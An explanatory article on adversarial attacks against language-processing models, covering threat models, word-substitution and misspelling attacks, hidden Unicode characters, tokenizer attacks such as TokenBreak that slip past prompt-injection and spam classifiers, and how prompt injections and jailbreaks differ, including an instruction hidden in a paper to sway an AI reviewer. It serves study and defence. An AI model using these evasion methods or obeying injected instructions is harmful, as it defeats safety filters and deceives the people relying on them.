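# Adversarial attacks on language-processing models: attack families, threat models and the relation to backdoors

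## What an adversarial example is when the input is text

An adversarial attack on a language-processing model is a deliberate change to a text that makes the model give a wrong answer even though the right answer hasn't changed. The altered text is an adversarial example. In an example from *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a classifier built on BERT, a language model from Google, labels film reviews as positive or negative. It gives "Perfect performance by the actor" a 99% probability of being positive. When "Spotless" replaces "Perfect", the label becomes negative, with a probability that rounds to 100%.

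Spammers look for such texts to get past filters, and researchers look for them because a model can score well on an ordinary test set and still fail on inputs that a person finds easy. Attacks that use these texts are called evasion attacks, and they change the input at test time but leave the model unchanged. An attacker who can tamper with the training data or the weights has other options, such as planting a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger.

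### From words to probabilities

A text classifier takes in a string and outputs a probability for each possible label. It calculates these probabilities with arithmetic, so the string must first be converted into numbers. A tokenizer splits the string into tokens, the model's units of input, which are usually smaller than words, as Mueller (2026) explains in *Words, Morphemes, and Characters*. Common words tend to be single tokens, while rare words tend to be split. For example, the textbook chapter *Tokenizers* divides "unforeseen" into "un", "fore" and "seen". Each token has an integer key in a fixed vocabulary, and the key identifies a row in a table. That row is the token's embedding, a list of numbers learned in training that represents the token in all later computation.

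Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, used a small film-review classifier. Its vocabulary held 10,000 frequent words, plus one entry for all other words. Each word became 128 numbers, called its embedding, so a review of 71 words (about the average length) became a grid of 71 rows and 128 columns. An LSTM, a network that works through a sequence step by step and carries a memory forward, turned each row into a new vector. The next layer averaged those vectors, and the last one produced scores for "negative" and "positive". Current classifiers also begin with embeddings and end with scores, but the layers in between are different and much larger.

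The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If label k has score zₖ, its probability is

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

so scores of 2 for positive and 0 for negative give about 0.88 and 0.12.

Training also needs a loss, J, which measures how wrong the model is on an example. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. In the example above, the loss is about 0.13 if the review is positive and about 2.13 if it is negative. The gradient of the loss gives, for each adjustable number, the rate at which the loss rises as that number grows. Training uses an algorithm called back-propagation to compute the gradient with respect to the weights, then moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker who has the weights can hold them fixed, use the same algorithm to compute the gradient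 with respect to the input, and look for a change to the input that raises the loss.

### The definition

Write f(x) for the label to which the model gives the highest probability on text x, and y for the correct label. An altered text x′ is an adversarial example if

f(x) = y,  f(x′) ≠ y,  and x′ ∈ S(x)

where S(x) is the perturbation set, all the altered versions of x that the attacker may use. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, give the same first two conditions but write the altered input as x + η, the original plus a small perturbation. That notation comes from work on images, and a set suits text better.

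The condition f(x) = y rules out inputs that the model already got wrong. Most of the difficulty is in defining S(x). If the set were unrestricted, "The film was dreadful" would count as a successful attack on "The film was wonderful", even though the correct answer changed and the model's output changed to match. Every member of S(x) must therefore still have y as its correct answer. The formula doesn't enforce this, so whoever defines the set has to ensure it.

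The attack as defined is untargeted, since any wrong label will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a label t other than y and needs f(x′) = t. This is a stricter condition unless there are only two labels, in which case the two kinds of attack are the same. Older security papers use the word "targeted" differently. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) reserve it for attacks on a specific set of samples, such as one user's. They call an attack "error-specific" if it requires a particular wrong label and "error-generic" if any wrong label will do.

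### Why the image recipe fails on text

For images there is a recipe that takes one line. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, keep only the sign of each entry, and add a small step ε in that direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Changing each pixel value by at most ε can have a large effect on the output. Goodfellow and colleagues explain this with a weighted sum. If the input has n numbers and the weights have average size m, moving every number by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by ε·m·n. They used ε = 0.007 to change an image network's answer. For an image with 150,000 pixel values and weights of average size 0.1, that step would shift the sum by 105, although no one looking at the picture could see the change.

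The same calculation works on embeddings, and the gradient is just as easy to compute, but the attacker has to submit text. Papernot and colleagues' classifier had about 10,000 legitimate points in a 128-dimensional space, one for each vocabulary entry, so a small step away from the point for "good" lands on a point that matches no word. They instead picked a word in the review, computed the direction in embedding space that would most reduce the probability of the current label, and substituted the dictionary word that lay most nearly in that direction. Repeating this changed the label on all 2,000 training reviews, with about nine words altered in each.

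The examples are poor, though. In the review that begins "I wouldn't rent this one", the method replaced "I" with "Excellent", which made the sentence ungrammatical. Papernot and colleagues left grammar and meaning to future work, so their figure of 100% measures how well the gradient-based method works when almost nothing restricts the substitutions.

For images, a bound on ε keeps the change invisible, and an invisible change cannot alter what the picture shows. In text, any edit can be noticed, because two texts cannot be indistinguishable unless they are identical, as TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* points out (characters that look alike are a partial exception). A small edit can also change the meaning a great deal, since deleting "not" can reverse a review. Attackers therefore aim for one of two kinds of similarity. Some keep the text looking almost the same, changing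 a few characters as if by a typing error, while others change the wording and try to keep the meaning.

Words are also discrete, so an attacker can't change one gradually into another and has to search among possible substitutions. A 20-word review with ten possible substitutes for each word has 11²⁰ versions, about 7 × 10²⁰. Gradients can guide the search, but the attacker still needs a procedure for choosing whole words.

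### From spam filters to reading comprehension

People were attacking text classifiers well before anyone perturbed an image to fool a neural network. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes spammers who added innocent words to their emails and broke up suspicious words with stray punctuation. The paper models this as a game in which each change to a message has a cost to the spammer. The spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that makes the filter label the message innocent, and gives up if the cost exceeds the gain. Changes have a cost partly because an email edited too heavily no longer sells the product. This is an early form of the requirement that an altered text still serve its purpose.

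In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) recalls testing a statistical filter in 2004 with messages padded with random words. Only 0.04% of them got through. When the sender could learn which messages had arrived, 10,000 emails to a single user were enough to find a small set of words that worked.

The name "adversarial example" came later, from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which showed that changes too small to see could alter an image classifier's answer. Biggio and Roli object to histories that begin with deep networks, and point out that Biggio's group reached gradient-based attacks in parallel, starting from malware and spam detection. They have a stake in the chronology, but the 2004 paper supports their objection.

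Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, applied the idea to question answering. They used SQuAD, a dataset of 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which every answer is a span of the paragraph. The best system at the time scored 84.7 F1 and people scored 91.2, where F1 measures the word overlap between the given answer and the correct one, up to 100. Jia and Liang suspected that systems were matching keywords. To test this, they added a distracting sentence to the end of each paragraph and left the original text unchanged. Paraphrasing the paragraphs would have been a more natural test, but automatic paraphrase too often changed the meaning.

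Their main method, AddSent, builds the sentence from the question:

1. It alters the question so that a statement based on it cannot contradict the true answer. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about an NBC division and foreign distribution.
2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a fixed list, here "Central Park".
3. About 50 hand-written rules join the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
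4. Five crowdworkers each repair the grammar, and three more throw out versions that are ungrammatical or that contradict the correct answer. The attack tries the survivors on the model and keeps the most damaging.

On 1,000 sampled questions, the average F1 of sixteen published models fell from 75.4 to 36.4. When the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely answered incorrectly, they took their answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. A second method, AddAny, did not require the added text to be grammatical. It searched for ten words in any order, using up to thousands of queries per question, and lowered the average F1 of those four models to 6.7.

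People's scores also fell on AddSent, from 92.6 to 79.5, but this drop overstates the attack's effect on them. AddSent takes the worst result over as many as five versions of each question, and with five groups of readers, one is likely to make a mistake unrelated to the attack. When one approved sentence was chosen at random instead, people scored 89.2, while the models still showed most of their earlier drop.

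Jia and Liang's distinction between oversensitivity and overstability is still useful for reading this literature. Image attacks exploit oversensitivity, in which a model reacts to a change that does not matter. The sentences Jia and Liang added to paragraphs exploited the opposite fault, overstability, in which a model fails to distinguish a sentence that answers the question from one that merely shares its words. Each added sentence changes the paragraph's meaning by making a new claim, but it still meets the definition of an adversarial example because the correct answer stays the same.

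They also retrained one model on such sentences. Its F1 under AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4, but it reached only 39.2 on a variant that used different fake answers and put the sentence at the start of the paragraph. The model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence. All these systems predate BERT, so the scores are out of date. The follow-up work listed in *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019) includes a more varied version of AddSent, meant to stop models learning such shortcuts, and SQuAD 2.0, which added questions that have no answer in the paragraph.

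### Sorting attacks, and taking one apart

A survey by Zhang and colleagues, released as a preprint in 2019, was an early attempt to organise the resulting work. The journal version, *Adversarial attacks on deep-learning models in natural language processing* (2020), analyses 40 representative works from 2017 onwards. The survey credits Jia and Liang with the first such attack on a deep network for text, but Papernot and colleagues' adversarial film reviews came fifteen months earlier. It sorts attacks mainly by what the attacker knows about the model. It also groups them by whether they are targeted, by granularity (whether they alter characters, words or sentences), by application and by type of network.

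Such labels describe a finished attack without explaining how it works. TextAttack, the software toolkit that Morris and colleagues built, divides any attack into four parts:

- The **goal function** decides, from the model's output, whether the attack has succeeded.
- The **transformation** generates candidate changes to a text.
- The **constraints** reject candidates that stray too far from the original.
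- The **search method** decides which candidates to try and in what order.

In an invented example, a classifier gives the review "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" a 0.88 probability of being positive. The goal is any label other than positive, so the attack succeeds once that probability drops below 0.5. The transformation replaces a word with one of its neighbours in an embedding table. The constraints allow at most two replacements, require each new word to have the same part of speech as the old one, set a minimum similarity between the old and new sentences, and forbid replacing function words such as "the" and "but".

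A common greedy search method deletes each remaining word in turn and measures how far the positive probability falls. The probability falls to 0.41 without "superb", 0.80 without "acting" and 0.86 without "plot", but rises without "thin". The search therefore starts with "superb" and goes on to "acting".

| Word | Candidate | Constraints | Probability of positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | superbly | fails: part of speech | not tried |
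| superb | awful | fails: similarity | not tried |
| superb | splendid | passes | 0.71 |
| superb | terrific | passes | 0.58 |
| acting | performance | passes, with "terrific" kept | 0.46 |

The result is "The plot is thin but the performance is terrific", which the classifier labels negative and any reader would call positive. The attack took eight queries: one for the original, four for the deletions and three for candidates. The "awful" row is a concern because words of opposite meaning appear in similar contexts, so they often have similar embeddings, and an automatic similarity score may let such a word through. The attack would then be counted as a success even though the review really had become negative, so human readers have to check the output.

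Jia and Liang's attack also fits the scheme. Its goal is to lower the model's F1, its transformation appends a sentence, crowdworkers enforce its constraints, and its search tries up to five sentences and keeps the one that gives the lowest F1. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a later survey, uses the same four parts and treats every attack as a constrained search.

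The parts are interchangeable. Of the 16 published attacks that Morris and colleagues rebuilt in their toolkit, half use the greedy search just described and differ in their goals, transformations or constraints. If one attack changes more labels than another, it may have a better search or just looser constraints, and readers can't tell which from the success rates alone.

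## Stating the threat model before testing

An attack's success rate depends on what the attacker can see and do, as well as on the constraints. An attacker who can read the model's probabilities and submit 3,000 versions of a review will usually do better than one who submits a single version without seeing the model's output. A tester therefore has to state the threat model first: the attacker's goal, knowledge, permitted changes and resource limits.

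Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, provide the official US vocabulary for this. Their taxonomy, issued by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also covers images, malware and privacy. For a text model, the tester has seven questions to answer:

1. What does the attacker want? They may want to stop the system from working, make it give wrong outputs, or extract private information. NIST calls these attacks on availability, integrity and privacy, and adversarial examples attack integrity. For generative models NIST adds misuse, which means getting around the owner's restrictions. The tester should also say whether any wrong label will do.
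2. At which stage do they act? Poisoning happens during training and evasion happens during use. A backdoor attacker needs access at both stages, first to plant the behaviour and later to put the trigger in an input.
3. What do they know about the model, its training data and its defences?
4. What output do they see?
5. How many queries may they make?
6. What may they change?
7. Who reads the text afterwards, and does that person's reaction matter to the attacker?

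The third question includes who moves first, a point Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) make about defences in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. If the attacker must choose a method first, the defender can collect examples of its output and train on them. If the defender moves first, the attacker can study the finished defence and design around it, so a defence that works well in the first situation may fail in the second.

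### Levels of access

A white-box attack uses the model's weights and gradients. Under NIST's broader definition, the attacker also knows the training data and any defence. Few real attackers know that much, but the assumption lets a tester look for the worst case. NIST calls an attack "gray-box" when the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's architecture but not its weights.

Attackers without the weights have to rely on what the model returns. In a score-based attack they see the probability of each label, and in a hard-label attack they see only the final decision. Some papers call score-based attacks "soft-label", and NIST calls hard-label attacks "decision-based".

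In the previous section's worked example, the search kept "terrific" because the scores showed that it lowered the positive probability, although the label had not yet changed. A hard-label attacker would not have known that this replacement helped, and would have had to find two replacements that worked together. With ten candidates for each of the two words, that could take 100 queries, while the score-based search needs at most 20.

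Hard-label attacks often start with a large change to the text and then reduce it. *TextHacker* (2022) describes one that replaces many words at random until the label is wrong, then searches for a version closer to the original that the model still gets wrong. The first step finds an error quickly but damages the text, and the attack uses most of its queries to repair it.

In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the text on a substitute model and then submits it to the target. According to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers used a substitute they had trained to evade the email protection system of the security company Proofpoint. A transfer attack can need no queries, and *Q-FAKER* (2025) tests a query-free method on detectors of spam, toxic language, disinformation and sensitive information. But some attackers train the substitute on the target's answers, and those queries should count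 toward the query budget.

The table shows how each family of attack works at each level of access.

| Attack family | White-box | Score-based | Hard-label | Transfer, no queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing characters | gradients show which characters matter | scores show which words matter | trial and error | fixed rules, or edits found on a substitute |
| Replacing words with near-synonyms | gradients or scores guide the search | keep the replacement that lowers the score most | start from a wrong label and work back | replacements found on a substitute |
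| Choosing tokens by gradient | available | not available directly | not available directly | on the substitute only |
| Rewriting to a chosen syntax | keep the version with the highest loss | keep the version with the lowest score | try versions until the label changes | submit one version blind |
| Rewriting with a language model and feedback | any internal signal can serve as feedback | scores serve as feedback | only pass or fail serves as feedback | feedback comes from the substitute |

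Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, doubt that score-based attacks deserve so much research. They argue that someone attacking a content filter learns only whether a message got through, and that someone testing their own model can use the weights. That seems right for content filters, but Vassilev and colleagues note that a cloud service may return confidence scores to anyone who queries it, so a score-based attacker is realistic there.

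Different papers can also give the same attack different levels of access. TextFooler, a well-known word-replacement attack, was designed to use the model's scores. Chen and colleagues gave it only the final decisions, and it succeeded on 10.4% of texts in a hate-speech dataset. *LBA* (2026), which proposes a hard-label attack for small query budgets, gives TextFooler the scores when comparing the two attacks. A reader who compares TextFooler's results across papers has to check whether each paper provided scores or only decisions.

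Query budgets vary even more. *Learning to Attack* (2020) says that attacks normally needed thousands of queries to reach a high success rate, which it considers impractical. In *BufferSearch* (2023), experiments without a query limit averaged from about 52 to about 3,300 queries. The paper also tested limits of 30 to 750 queries on one set of film reviews and 100 to 2,500 on two other review datasets. Reporting success at several limits is more useful than giving a single figure, because readers can look up the budget that fits their own system. Some systems allow very few queries. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a social media site might ban a user at the first attempt to upload prohibited material. By 2026, researchers were testing attacks that rewrite a text with only ten queries.

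### Must the change be invisible?

Many papers assume by default that the attacker may make only small changes and that nobody should notice them. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) states outright that attacks must be imperceptible.

Five years earlier, Gilmer and colleagues had looked for a real attacker bound by that rule and failed to find one. They were writing mainly about defences for image models. More than fifty papers had used the same setup, in which the attacker receives a random example and may change it only by a small numerical amount. Gilmer and colleagues compared this with five possible rules:

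- Indistinguishable perturbation: the attacker starts from a given example, and no person can detect the change. They found no convincing case.
- Content-preserving perturbation: the attacker starts from a given example and may change anything except its content. Someone streaming a pay-per-view boxing match illegally can crop the picture, and the viewers won't mind.
- Non-suspicious input: the attacker may submit anything that looks real to a person, such as a face in a disguise that guards do not notice.
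- Content-constrained input: the attacker may submit anything that carries a certain payload. Spam is the standard example.
- Unconstrained input: the attacker may submit anything at all, for instance to unlock a stolen phone by face recognition.

Gilmer and colleagues accept that subtlety can help an attacker, for example by delaying detection, but argue that attackers rarely need it. An attacker who fails with an invisible change can try a visible one. There may also be an easier way to do the damage. Papers often motivated their defences with the example of a stop sign altered so that a self-driving car misreads it, but an attacker could knock the sign over instead.

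Gilmer and colleagues also tested a leading defence for a model that reads handwritten digits. The defence was built to resist small pixel changes, and other researchers had tried and failed to break it with them. It failed completely when Gilmer and colleagues changed the background pixels as much as they liked but left the digit legible. Even drawing a randomly oriented line across the image fooled the model, after a median of six queries.

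For text, these rules also affect what a tester can measure. A spammer who writes an email from scratch has no original text to alter, so the definition in the previous section does not apply directly. The tester can instead start with a list of messages a spammer would want delivered and count how many get through in some form.

Chen and colleagues similarly argue that attacks on language models should put fooling the detector, keeping the harmful meaning and using few queries ahead of small changes and good grammar. Someone who wants to post an insult past a filter needs the filter to accept it and readers to understand it, so odd spacing or a few stray words at the end don't matter. Chen and colleagues also say that fluency still matters for spam and fake news, and should give way only when it conflicts with the main goals.

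The paper that introduced Advbench, a collection of ten datasets on security tasks, also introduced ROCKET, an attack that uses simple character edits and added words and needs no technical expertise. Against BERT-based classifiers on the hate-speech dataset, ROCKET succeeded 72.4% of the time, with an average of 18.5 queries. BERT-Attack, which uses a language model to choose replacement words, succeeded 56.8% of the time, with about 139 queries. Human annotators rated whether the toxic texts kept their harmful meaning after each attack, with a maximum score of 2. ROCKET scored 1.98 and BERT-Attack 0.35, so many of the texts BERT-Attack got past the classifier would have been useless to a real attacker.

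These results support the priorities better than they support ROCKET itself, which had the highest success rate on only four of the ten datasets. The competing attacks also had to work without scores, although most were designed to use them, and BERT was the only target. However, Vassilev and colleagues provide some field evidence from a commercial phishing-page detector that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them. The attackers had made these by simple means such as cropping, masking and blurring, and none had used an optimisation method.

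In their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues accepted visible errors only in examples meant to make a model more robust, because a person or a grammar checker would catch them in a real attack. Chen and colleagues later reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They want changes to training examples to be small, and they allow visible changes in attacks.

The answer to the seventh question settles most of this disagreement. People who want to watch the boxing match are on the attacker's side and will put up with a bad picture. The target of an insult only has to understand it. But Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, reply to Chen and colleagues that a fake review or a phishing email has to convince its reader. They also treat suspicion as a matter of degree. One attack in their examples changes "graced" to "gaced" in a film review, which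 looks like an ordinary typo. Another changes the same review's "american teen comedies" to "usa childish comedies", and a reader would probably suspect a machine had altered it.

Subtle changes are also worth studying even if no attacker would make them. Ian Goodfellow, who helped to invent the image recipe in the previous section, is one of Gilmer's co-authors, and in a footnote he defends research on small changes as basic science that may later matter for security. Small changes originally appealed to researchers because a small enough change should leave the correct answer the same, so they could test a model on millions of new inputs without paying anyone to label them. This works less well for text, but the purpose is the same. A tester learns from the "Spotless" review that the classifier handles praise badly, whether or not anyone would exploit it.

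Chen and colleagues agree that near-synonym attacks are useful for evaluating and explaining models, but they object to presenting the results as evidence about security. For evaluation, they recommend giving the attack white-box access, since the aim is to find and fix the model's errors.

### Prompt injections and jailbreaks

People often confuse adversarial examples with two other kinds of attack on instruction-following models, prompt injections and jailbreaks. The glossary by Vassilev and colleagues defines an adversarial example as a modified input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. A prompt injection exploits the way an application joins untrusted text to instructions from a more trusted source, such as the developer. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get around restrictions on the model's output.

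Suppose a company uses a language model to label film reviews. If someone rewords a negative review and the model mistakes it for a positive one, the reworded review is an adversarial example. If they add a sentence ordering the model to answer "positive", that is a prompt injection. It can work because the model receives its instructions and the review in the same stream of text and may follow an order from either. A jailbreak tries to make the model produce something its developer has forbidden, such as instructions for a crime. There may be no correct label for that output, so the tester has to judge whether it breaks the rules.

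An injection is direct if the attacker is the one using the model. It is indirect if the attacker plants the instruction in a web page, email or document that the model will process for someone else. NIST calls the ability to plant instructions this way "resource control".

The categories overlap. The instruction added to the film review doesn't change the review's correct label, so it meets the formal definition of an adversarial example if the perturbation set allows extra sentences. An injection can also serve as a jailbreak. Even the NIST taxonomy does not separate the categories strictly. Its discussion of evasion in text includes an attack that gets harmful information from a chatbot by drawing a forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters. Testers should still report adversarial examples, injections and jailbreaks separately, because they need different remedies. Keeping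 instructions strictly apart from data would stop the injected instruction, but the model could still misclassify the reworded review.

### Three cases

A spammer wants a filter to let an advertisement through. They attack while the filter is in use, although a filter that learns from users' reports could also be open to poisoning. They probably don't know the model, but they can send mail to their own account and see whether it arrives, which gives them hard-label access. They can make many attempts until the provider blocks the sender. They may write anything, as long as the reader can still understand the offer and, for a phishing email, believes it.

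The tester should therefore use hard-label and transfer attacks and report how many messages a spammer must send for each one that reaches an inbox. Even a 1% success rate would put 10,000 messages in inboxes for every million sent. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, no attack succeeded on more than 6.5% of spam. That is encouraging for the filter, but the attacks all started from existing emails, and a real spammer can write a new one.

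A researcher auditing an open model wants to know which mistakes it makes and why. They know its weights, see every output, can run as many queries as their computers allow, and leave the model unchanged. Because they are measuring what the model has learned, they should change a text only in ways that keep its correct answer the same, and have people check a sample. Only those checkers read the texts, so the texts need not look innocent, but they must be clear enough for the checkers to agree on the answer.

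This researcher should start with white-box attacks and run weaker ones as a check. An attacker with the weights can always ignore them, so if a hard-label attack finds more errors than a white-box attack under the same limits, something is wrong with the white-box attack. Gilmer and colleagues call this result "hardness inversion" and treat it as a sign of an incomplete evaluation. The audit also matters for products built on the model, since anyone can use the public weights to develop adversarial texts and then try them on those products.

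An author whose paper will be scored by a language model wants a higher score, so only errors that raise the score are useful to them. They attack while the model is in use, through a document it will read on someone else's behalf, which NIST would class as resource control. They may not know which model the journal or conference uses, or what instructions it has. They may see no score before the decision, and can usually submit only once. That leaves a transfer attack, in which they rewrite the paper until public models score it highly and hope the real one will too. Researchers have attacked automated reviewers by rewriting papers.

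The sixth question is the hardest in this case. The author may change the wording but not the claims or results, and clearer wording might deserve a higher score. The tester therefore can't count every higher score as an error, and needs human reviewers to score both versions without knowing which is which. If they also score the new version higher, the author may have improved the paper. Editors and other researchers may read the paper too, so strange phrasing could hurt the author more than a low score would. If the author instead hides an instruction for the model to recommend acceptance, the attack is an indirect prompt injection, and the tester should count it separately.

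## Changing characters and hidden encoding

People can usually recognize a misspelled word at once, but a classifier may not, because the misspelling changes the tokens it receives. A wrong letter or a change in capitalization can split a word into several tokens. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) gives an example from the tokenizer of Google's language model Gemma-2. In an ordinary sentence, "string" is one token (ID 2067), but "sTRIng" is three (IDs 485, 3475 and 8642). The input then no longer contains the embedding for "string", and the model has to recover the word from three pieces that appeared mostly in other words in its training data.

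Older classifiers with one table entry per word lost even more information. In Papernot and colleagues' film-review model, "wonderfull" and "dreadfull" would both have received the embedding for unknown words.

### Misspelling the words that matter

DeepWordBug, which Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, attacks a classifier in two steps. It first scores each word by how much the classifier's output depends on it. It then misspells the highest-scoring words by swapping two adjacent letters, or by substituting, deleting or inserting one. A misspelling almost never produces another word the model knows, because there are about eight billion seven-letter strings and a model's dictionary rarely contains more than 50,000 words.

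Gao and colleagues tested the attack on eight datasets, including news, product reviews and spam. They targeted an LSTM that read words and a convolutional network that read single characters. With up to 30 character edits per text, the LSTM lost 68% of its original accuracy on average and the character network lost 48%. When the misspelled words were chosen at random, the LSTM lost only about 7%, so most of the attack's effect came from choosing which words to misspell.

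Thirty edits is a generous limit, though. The news articles averaged 41 words, and each edit against the LSTM changed a different word, so the attack could misspell about three words in four. Gao and colleagues cite psychological studies showing that people can read text with a small number of typos, but this limit allows many more. The spam emails were longer, averaging 190 words, and on these the attack reduced the LSTM's accuracy from 96.4% to between 25.8% and 56.3%, depending on how it scored the words.

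*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) took the same approach to commercial services and changed far fewer words. The attack finds the sentences that contribute most to the label, then the important words in them. It tries five changes to each word and keeps the one that lowers the score most. Four alter characters: adding a space inside the word, deleting a letter, swapping two letters, or replacing a character with one that looks similar or is next to it on the keyboard. The fifth replaces the whole word with a near neighbour.

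On film reviews from the IMDB website, TextBugger succeeded every time against the sentiment services of Amazon and Microsoft, changing only 1.2% of the words for Amazon and 5.7% for Microsoft. DeepWordBug changed 10% of the words and succeeded 68.1% of the time against Amazon and 56.3% against Microsoft. TextBugger succeeded less often against Google's toxicity detector, Perspective, at 60.1%. Li and colleagues also asked people to label the texts. These readers gave 94.9% of the altered texts the original label, against 95.5% of the unaltered ones, and noticed only about 30% of the added errors. The companies said they would fix the problem in their next versions, so these figures describe the services of 2018.

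Changing the spaces in a text can disrupt a model more than changing its letters. *All You Need is "Love"* (2018), a study of hate-speech detectors, points out that removing every space from a comment leaves a word-based model with one long unknown token, while a character-based model loses only the spaces. Training word-based models on comments with extra spaces is a poor defence against inserted spaces, because a word of n letters can be split in n − 1 places and the number of combinations across a sentence soon becomes unmanageable.

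In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) found that models that read pieces of words were more vulnerable to misspellings than models that read whole words. On short film reviews, one well-chosen edit lowered BERT's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%, and two lowered it to 24.6%. One edit lowered a word-level LSTM's accuracy from 79.2% to 58.6%. The LSTM treated nearly every misspelling of "beautiful" as the same unknown word, so trying a different misspelling did not help the attacker. BERT split each misspelling differently, which gave the attacker many more inputs to try.

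Those are worst-case figures, since Pruthi and colleagues let the attacker try every permitted edit, and a real attacker might run out of queries. The edits were mild. They left the first and last letters of each word unchanged, and readers recognized the original sentiment in 48 of 50 altered reviews and 49 of 50 unaltered ones.

### Text that looks unchanged

A careful reader can spot all of those edits. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, describe changes that even a careful reader would miss. They depend on the difference between how a computer stores text and how it displays it. Under the Unicode standard, each character has a number, called a code point. To display the text, software applies rules about direction and control characters, and a font supplies a shape for each visible character. A tokenizer works from the stored code points, so two strings can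 look identical on screen and still give the model different inputs. Boucher and colleagues divide the possibilities into four classes:

- Invisible characters, such as the zero-width space, take up no room on the line. Inside a word, they can make the tokenizer split it into unfamiliar pieces.
- Look-alike letters, or homoglyphs, have the same or nearly the same shape. The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" are an example. In 2021, replacing one with the other in "paypal" made Google Translate output the Russian word for "father".
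- Reordering controls exist so that people can mix Hebrew or Arabic with English. An attacker can store an account number as 4321 and have it appear as 1234. In one of the paper's examples, the French translation gave the account as 4321.
- Deletion controls, such as the backspace, remove a character from the display but leave it in the stored text.

Boucher and colleagues tested these changes on five open models and three commercial services. The tasks were translation, toxicity detection, sentiment analysis, finding names in a text, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The attack could make up to five changes per text. It kept a population of 32 altered versions of each text and combined the better ones for up to ten rounds, or about 350 queries. All the systems were vulnerable to at least three of the four classes of change. The performance of IBM's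 toxicity classifier, for example, dropped by up to 75%.

The targeted attacks reached success rates of 80.0% on sentence pairs, 90.2% on names and 79.2% on sentiment. The first two figures overstate the attack's effectiveness. For sentence pairs, Boucher and colleagues used each of the three labels as a target, including the correct one, so about a third of the attempts would have succeeded with no change to the text. For names, they counted a success if even one token received the target label. More worryingly, hiding the model's probabilities hardly helped, since an attacker who saw only the chosen label still succeeded on 79.6% of sentence pairs.

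Invisible characters had no effect on IBM's classifier or on the models for named-entity recognition and sentiment analysis. Boucher and colleagues suspect that the tokenizers ignored those characters or that the training data included them. Testers should therefore try each class of encoding attack separately, because a model that is immune to one may fail on another.

The paper presents its attacks as the first imperceptible ones on modern language models, but *Fall of Giants* (2021) had described an attack with zero-width characters two months earlier. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) had already replaced letters with visually similar ones, which lowered model performance by up to 82% but affected human readers only mildly or not at all.

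The hidden characters also have to reach the model. Most systems do not copy deleted text to the clipboard, so an attacker who uses backspaces has to submit the encoded text directly. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) tested the other three classes on real phones. Invisible characters and look-alike letters survived delivery by SMS and by RCS, its successor, and looked the same on Android and iOS. Reordering failed because the messaging app corrupted the control character while the sender was writing the message.

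### Tokenizer attacks since 2025

Companies often place a small classifier in front of a language model or an inbox to block prompt injections, toxic text or spam. *The TokenBreak Attack* (Evans, Schulz and Yeung, 2025) showed how to get past some of these classifiers by adding letters to words. The added letters make the classifier's tokenizer split the words in the wrong places, but the intended recipient can still understand them.

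Evans and colleagues at the security company HiddenLayer found that the attack worked on models with two common types of tokenizer, byte-pair encoding and WordPiece, but not on models with a third type, Unigram. The difference may come from how the tokenizers split words. WordPiece starts at the left of a word and takes the longest piece in its vocabulary, so an extra letter at the front can shift every later split. Unigram picks the most probable way to split the whole word, which may keep the original word intact beside the extra letter. Models of the same family usually share a tokenizer type, so an attacker who knows the family can guess, before sending any queries, whether the attack will work.

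Look-alike letters also still work on some classifiers. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested a detector of AI-written text built on RoBERTa, a model from 2019. The detector coped well with paraphrasing and caught every unaltered sample. When look-alikes replaced 5% of the characters, about 15 per text, 13% of the samples escaped detection. At 20% the figure was 41%, and replacing more characters, even 89 per text, did not raise it. The result is a warning about old classifiers still in use, but it is little evidence about detectors built on newer models.

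### How much does cleaning the text remove?

Spell-checking and Unicode cleaning are obvious defences against this family of attacks, since they can undo changes before the model receives the text. Spell-checking is partly effective against misspellings. When Li and colleagues ran a spell-checker on TextBugger's output, the success rate on IMDB reviews fell from 100% to 20.8% against Amazon's service and to 32.2% against Microsoft's. The success rate against Perspective fell only from 60.1% to 35.6%. The checker corrected fewer than 10% of the whole-word replacements, and Li and colleagues point out that an attacker who expected a spell-checker could use more of them.

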